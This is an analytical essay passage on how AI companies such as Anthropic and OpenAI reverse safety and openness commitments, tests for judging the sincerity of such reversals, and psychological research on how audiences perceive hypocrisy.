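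Critics also object that Anthropic grades itself. It sets its own goals and decides whether it has met them. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that matched the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic declared the goal met in October 2026, almost three months early. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the risk assessment. Outside review is required only if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that an outsider would need to judge the risk.

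Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's reasoning obliged it to campaign harder for regulation, since the company blamed the lack of collective action. It has since done so, and in November Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block the training of dangerous models. On the 30th he announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company had also held back new models from general release until it could improve the filters that catch misuse (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

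The delay makes Anthropic's February argument less convincing by showing that one company can slow down briefly without waiting for the others. Defenders can reply that the pause promise was unnecessary, since Anthropic slowed down without it. But Anthropic can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses, and the old promise would have taken away at least part of that choice. The delay did not satisfy critics, and in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint matters for the calculation because the claim that Anthropic's own models add little risk depends on the same optimism.

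### Six tests of a reversal

Outsiders seldom learn what leaders were thinking, but they can check whether the organization stated its reason before it gained from the reversal, whether it follows that reason even when doing so hurts its interests, and whether it tried milder options. They can also check whether it announced the change, whether the change ends when the reason no longer applies, and who benefits. Any of these signs can mislead, partly because leaders who know what outsiders look for can arrange some of them in advance.

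A reason that leaders wrote down before they had anything to gain from it is less likely to be made up. Anthropic does fairly well on this test, because its 2023 footnote contained an early form of the argument from rivals. But leaders can also record a reason early to have it ready, as OpenAI's did when they forecast in 2018 that they would publish less. Outsiders may see only the records that one side in a lawsuit wants them to see. And a late reason can be honest. The physicists who asked for secrecy after the discovery of fission were responding to a fact only weeks old, which they could not have cited earlier.

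A sincere reason should sometimes stop an organization from doing what it wants. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Outsiders can rarely verify such a loss, and an apparent sacrifice can benefit the company. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the training delay. A company may also keep one promise at the expense of its business while dropping another. In the week that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it refused to give up its limits on military use and lost the Pentagon's business. The refusal is good evidence that the company will give up business for a principle, but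 weak evidence about why it withdrew the promise to pause.

An organization that had to change course would normally have tried something less drastic first. OpenAI, for example, could have kept its ban on military uses and added an exception for cybersecurity. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability level. But milder options are easy to list afterwards, and some would not have worked. Leaders can also try one halfheartedly so they can report that it failed. Sometimes there is no time to try anything. Swiss-Prot had two months to find money, and a long experiment with voluntary fees could have closed the database.

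Announcing a change lets people object. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with its reasons, and it publishes marked-up comparisons for most revisions. OpenAI published no such comparison when it deleted its ban on military use. But even a published change can go unnoticed. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It called the revision minor, and brought in the ASL-3 safeguards the same month. An organization can also break a promise by doing nothing, which leaves no change to announce. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and it never clearly did. Silence is occasionally the right choice. If physicists had announced in 1940 that they were withholding a measurement of carbon, they would have shown the Germans what to investigate.

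If the stated reason is the real one, the organization should restore its commitment when that reason no longer applies. Swiss-Prot became free to companies again once it had public money. But some reasons, such as competition, never lapse, because a successful company always has competitors. An organization may also restore a commitment for a different reason from the one it gave, as Elastic did when it added an open-source license after Amazon had built its own copy of the software. Or it may be unable to restore the commitment. The physicists who had voluntarily closed their field found after the war that the government now controlled it. Anthropic said that it needed collective action before it could promise more, so if a strong AI law passed, outsiders could see whether the company restored its promise.

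Profit is easy to find but also easy to misread. Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI has made him a billionaire, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut nine months after withdrawing a promise that could have halted its main business. Investors would presumably have asked about that promise. But nearly everything that helps a growing company enriches its shareholders, including decisions that are also good for the public, so a gain is a reason to examine the other evidence more closely. The absence of a gain also proves little, because people can benefit in ways that don't appear in the accounts. MIRI earned nothing by keeping its research private, but its researchers avoided criticism of work that later failed.

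## How audiences judge an organization that changes its mind

Most outsiders read a short statement or a news report about a reversal, compare it with what they remember of the promise, and decide quickly whether anyone has deceived them. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, mostly by describing a person who changes position and asking volunteers what they think.

### Moral and practical promises

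*Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Kreps, Laurin and Merritt, 2017) reports the largest set of experiments, 15 studies with 5,552 participants. They compare leaders who first defended a position on moral grounds with leaders who first defended it on practical grounds. The studies tested whether audiences see a leader who gives up a moral position as hypocritical or as brave enough to learn, and whether this depends on the audience's own opinion of the issue.

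*Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes a typical study. Nearly 800 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, read a statement by a member of Congress about the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some read a moral argument ("it's a matter of justice") and others a practical one, such as the cost of changing government systems. They rated the politician, learned that the politician had changed sides, read the new reason, and rated the politician again. Every politician changed sides, so the experiment measured how much more their ratings suffered if they had first taken a moral stand.

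In studies of politicians who changed their minds, participants judged those who had begun with a moral argument more harshly. Other studies found the same effect in business settings, such as a manager choosing an environmentally friendly supplier. In *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, the philosopher Kyle Fritz reports how often each result appeared.

| Judgement of leaders who had first taken a moral position | Studies that measured it | Statistically significant | In the predicted direction |
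|---|---|---|---|
| More hypocritical | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Less effective | 15 | 5 | 14 |
| Less worthy of support | 5 | 3 | 4 |

There is strong evidence that people call it hypocrisy when a leader breaks a moral promise, but weaker evidence that this has practical consequences. Fradera calls the effect modest, which would explain why some studies missed it. Many people may therefore go on supporting the leader.

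People who agreed with the leader's new position also saw hypocrisy, though slightly less. In Zhang's experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement, by contrast, readers' reactions depended on which candidate they preferred. The difference may arise because *Nature* had not broken a rule of its own.

Explanations helped very little. Participants still saw leaders who kept the same moral value and changed only the conclusion as hypocritical, for example when a leader said that justice meant never risking the execution of an innocent person. Kreps and colleagues found some evidence that leaders looked more courageous, though no less hypocritical, when they attributed the change to a transforming experience, such as time spent with a prisoner on death row, or to pressure from outside circumstances.

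Organizations often blame outside pressure, as Anthropic did when it cited its rivals. On this evidence, that explanation may earn some respect for the decision without removing the charge of hypocrisy. It worked for leaders who blamed circumstances instead of admitting they had changed their minds. Ilya Sutskever was more candid when he said "We were wrong" about OpenAI's openness, but his admission would probably have earned less credit.

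Moral language does help leaders at first. The Association for Psychological Science's *CEOs Perceived as Moral Rally More Support* describes an experiment in which people were significantly more supportive of a chief executive's free lunch program when the executive gave moral reasons for it. In *U professor's study illustrates risks for a leader who changes mind*, Adams quotes Kreps as saying that leaders who take a moral stance "look inspiring and persuasive at first." Founders therefore gain from moral promises when they most need staff and donors, and they or their successors are penalized only if the organization later changes course.

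### Motive and surprise

London Business School's *When leaders change their minds* explains that Daniel Effron and three co-authors treat hypocrisy as an audience's interpretation of why words and deeds differ. They dispute the usual definition, which is failing to practise what one preaches. People forgive an inconsistency if they think the leader was balancing conflicting values. New evidence about motives can therefore change how people judge an old reversal. OpenAI's creation of a company in 2019 looked more like a response to the cost of computers before the public could read Greg Brockman's private question about what would take him to $1 billion.

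Jacob Teeny, Jaroth Lanzalotta and Richard Petty offered a simpler explanation for the effect that Kreps and colleagues had found. They suspected that people judge others harshly for abandoning a moral position because they don't expect it. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023) describes their experiments. Participants read about Cody, who opposed the death penalty as either wrong or too expensive and then voted for it. They found him more hypocritical when his objection had been moral, but they had also expected that opinion to be harder to change and were more surprised by his vote.

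The researchers then removed morality from the story. A man served vanilla ice cream at a party after either insisting on chocolate or saying he mildly preferred it. Participants found him more surprising and more hypocritical when he had insisted. This suggests that a promise can cause trouble later even if it has nothing to do with ethics. Elastic's 2018 promise never to change its software license was a commercial matter, but by saying "never", the company told users not to expect a change.

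Participants judged a change of mind as less hypocritical when it was less surprising. They were more lenient toward someone from an invented historical culture whose members often changed their moral beliefs, and toward a man who had happened to hear moral arguments for the death penalty before he voted for it. An organization that often breaks its promises may therefore look less hypocritical each time, because nobody expects better. Teeny warns against excusing politicians on this basis.

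In *Hypocrisy judgements are affected by target attitude strength and attitude moralization*, Vaughan-Johnston (2023) found that people who acted against their stated opinion were judged almost as hypocritical if they had called the opinion certain as if they had called the behavior morally wrong. About 100 people, recruited online in Britain, read short stories about someone who did something harmless, such as eating candy, and rated that person's hypocrisy from 0 to 100. The average rating was 27 if the person had expressed no opinion beforehand, 59 if the person had claimed to dislike the behavior, 70 if the person had also called this opinion certain and unlikely to change, and 72 if the person had called the behavior morally wrong.

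A later experiment in the same paper still found a difference: participants accepted circumstances as an excuse for acting against a strong personal conviction, but not for acting against a moral one. They also assumed that people with moral views would impose them on others. That assumption is awkward for an organization that presents its own rule as an example to its field, as Anthropic did with its safety policy. The finding about excuses agrees with Kreps and colleagues but fits less well with Teeny's case of the man who heard new arguments before voting. Perhaps new arguments explain why someone's beliefs changed, while an excuse explains only why the person acted against a belief they still hold.

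### Why founders write "never"

Teeny's results seem to imply that founders should admit in advance that they may change their minds, but *When Hypocrisy is Rewarded* (2021), a conference presentation of five studies with 3,080 participants, gives them a reason not to. The studies compared people who said "It is never okay to lie" and then lied with people who said "It is sometimes okay to lie" and behaved accordingly. Participants trusted the absolutists more, thought better of their character and gave them more political support, even though few participants believed in absolute honesty themselves.

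If this carries over to organizations, founders gain by promising without exceptions even when they expect to make some. Several have done so while putting the exceptions where fewer people would look. OpenAI's 2015 announcement promised to share its patents with the world, while its certificate of incorporation said it would open-source technology "when applicable." Anthropic put the exception to its promise to pause in a footnote. Organizations that do this gain the trust that absolute wording attracts and can later cite the exception in their defense. People who read only the main text will be the most surprised when the exception is used.

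The liars in these studies broke their rule but never withdrew it, whereas the leaders in Kreps's studies withdrew theirs openly. Neither set of experiments compared the two directly. But if both results hold, an organization may be judged more harshly for withdrawing a promise than for ignoring it. Anthropic would then be judged less harshly over its promise to define ASL-4, which it never clearly kept, than over its promise to pause, which it withdrew with a long explanation. This would give organizations a bad incentive, because outsiders can dispute an explanation but may not notice that a promise is being ignored.

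Founders can avoid part of this problem by making an absolute promise about something narrow. CERN's convention rules out all work for military requirements, and CERN has been able to keep the rule because it covers only one kind of work. Founders who need an exception can state it beside the promise and name who will decide when it applies. The five studies do not show how people would react to a promise with a stated exception. It is more specific than "sometimes," and readers might take that as a sign of seriousness, but they might also prefer a competitor who says "never."

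### Fritz's objection

Fritz thinks that the experiments exaggerate how often people see hypocrisy. Someone who genuinely changes position is not a hypocrite, because hypocrisy depends on what a person believes and wants as well as on inconsistency. In ordinary life, people judge sincerity by a speaker's face, voice and past, what the speaker gains, how quickly the change came and whether the speaker changes position often. The participants in Kreps's studies read only a few lines of text, sometimes beside a stock photograph. Fritz suggests that this is why their results do not fit cases like Barack Obama's announcement that he now supported same-sex marriage, which many people saw as courageous.

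A study by Doherty, Dowling and Miller, which Fritz cites, also supports the point about context. Participants judged a politician more harshly for changing position when the change was recent and when it concerned a subject they felt confident about, such as abortion. Fritz suggests that researchers could answer the objection by showing participants recordings of leaders explaining themselves, and telling some participants that the leader stood to lose by the change. They could also ask participants what they mean by hypocrisy, and discount the answers of those who point only to the inconsistency. Fritz doubts that any experiment could reproduce a long relationship between a leader and followers.

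The objection's point about faces and voices matters little for organizations, which usually explain a reversal in a written post much like the statements that participants read. The point is also doubtful for politicians. Fritz reports that people detect lies only 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, though laboratory tests leave out much that helps people judge honesty outside the lab.

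The context of a real reversal matters more, but it could make audiences judge the organization more harshly. OpenAI had already accepted money on condition that it restructure when it published its plan to end the nonprofit's control. A participant who learned this would probably trust its explanation less. Fritz concedes that mentioning a leader's gain would push participants toward cynicism. A better test of sincerity would follow an organization's own donors or members before and after a reversal, since they already know its history.

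Fritz's review also includes evidence from voters, who had all the context they wanted. Margit Tavits studied elections in 23 democracies over forty years and found that voters did not mind when parties shifted on practical matters, such as how to recover from a recession, but punished them for shifting on matters of principle.

### From leaders to organizations

Tavits's result is the most useful of these for judging organizations, because parties outlast their leaders, as laboratories and charities do. Fritz excludes business leaders because they work under different constraints, although Kreps and colleagues found the same effect for chief executives. A new director who ends a predecessor's policy has not contradicted their own convictions, so people may see less hypocrisy than when a leader reverses their own position. But the organization keeps what the promise brought in, so a donor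 can complain of a broken bargain, which is more serious than inconsistency.

Polls about OpenAI offer only indirect evidence. OpenAI entered the Axios Harris ranking of the reputations of 100 prominent companies at No. 68, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024). Axios (2026) again reported it at No. 68 in May 2026, more than six months after it had removed its profit caps. The pollsters revised their scoring method that year, according to Axios' notes on the ranking, so the two positions are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that OpenAI's reputation collapsed. In 2024 Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did, and by 2026 the gap between the parties had grown to 12 points.

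Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and withdrew its promise to pause in the same week. Three months later, it ranked No. 15 in a poll. The refusal was front-page news, but probably few of the people polled had heard about the promise.

Other polls brief people before asking their opinion. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, showed voters demonstrations of OpenAI's model GPT-4o, and afterwards 57 percent were worried and 24 percent excited. They were reacting to the technology, though the institute also told them that the company had disbanded its team on long-term risks. The institute's *New Poll* reported that in November 2023 a majority of Americans thought Altman's dismissal and return had increased the need for regulation. These surveys show how people respond to material an advocate has chosen, which most of the public never sees.

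Only one of the polls, HackerNoon's *Should OpenAI Be Allowed to Become a For-Profit Company?*, asked directly about the end of OpenAI's nonprofit form. Its 505 respondents were self-selected readers of the technology website. Of these, 33 percent approved, 24 percent thought the change set a bad precedent, 10 percent would accept it with strict safeguards, and 32 percent did not care.

### Exit and voice

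An audience's opinion affects an organization only if the audience can act on it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond to an organization in decline: they leave (exit), or they stay and complain (voice). Complaints have force because people could leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most go first, and the organization loses its best critics, although loyalty keeps some of them there long enough to argue.

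| Audience | What it can see | Exit | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Internal arguments, often before the decision | Resigning, sometimes at the cost of shares | Petitions, refusing work, telling journalists |
| Donors | Public statements and reports | Withholding future gifts; past gifts stay behind | Complaints; rarely a lawsuit |
| Regulators | Documents they can demand | None | Conditions, backed by the threat of a lawsuit |
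| Customers and users | The product and its terms | Switching, or continuing an open-source copy | Complaints and public criticism |
| General public | Press reports | None, except as customers | Votes, and petitions to officials |

Staff know the most about the organization and can do the most damage by leaving, but they may use that power against a founding commitment. In 2018, Google employees protested Project Maven, and some resigned over it. In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to quit to get Altman reinstated, which weakened the board that was supposed to guard the mission.

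Donors have the least leverage once an organization has other money. When Musk stopped funding OpenAI, it turned to investors. A regulator cannot withdraw as a donor can, but an organization may be able to escape it by moving, as OpenAI's executives hinted when they discussed leaving California.

Audiences have more influence when people who know what happened reach people who can act on it. The petitions that preceded OpenAI's decision to leave its nonprofit in control came partly from former employees, who had seen the company from inside and no longer risked dismissal. Goldman reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that they called the original plan a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission. Fortune (2025) reported that when the company backed down, Altman conceded it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company."

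Hirschman also saw that people cannot fully leave an organization whose work affects everyone. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in public schools, and an engineer who resigns from an AI company is still affected by what it builds. This gives them a reason to stay and argue even when they are losing, which leaders can use to keep them. Alex Turner fought Google's Pentagon deal from inside Google DeepMind and published an account of the dispute only when he left.
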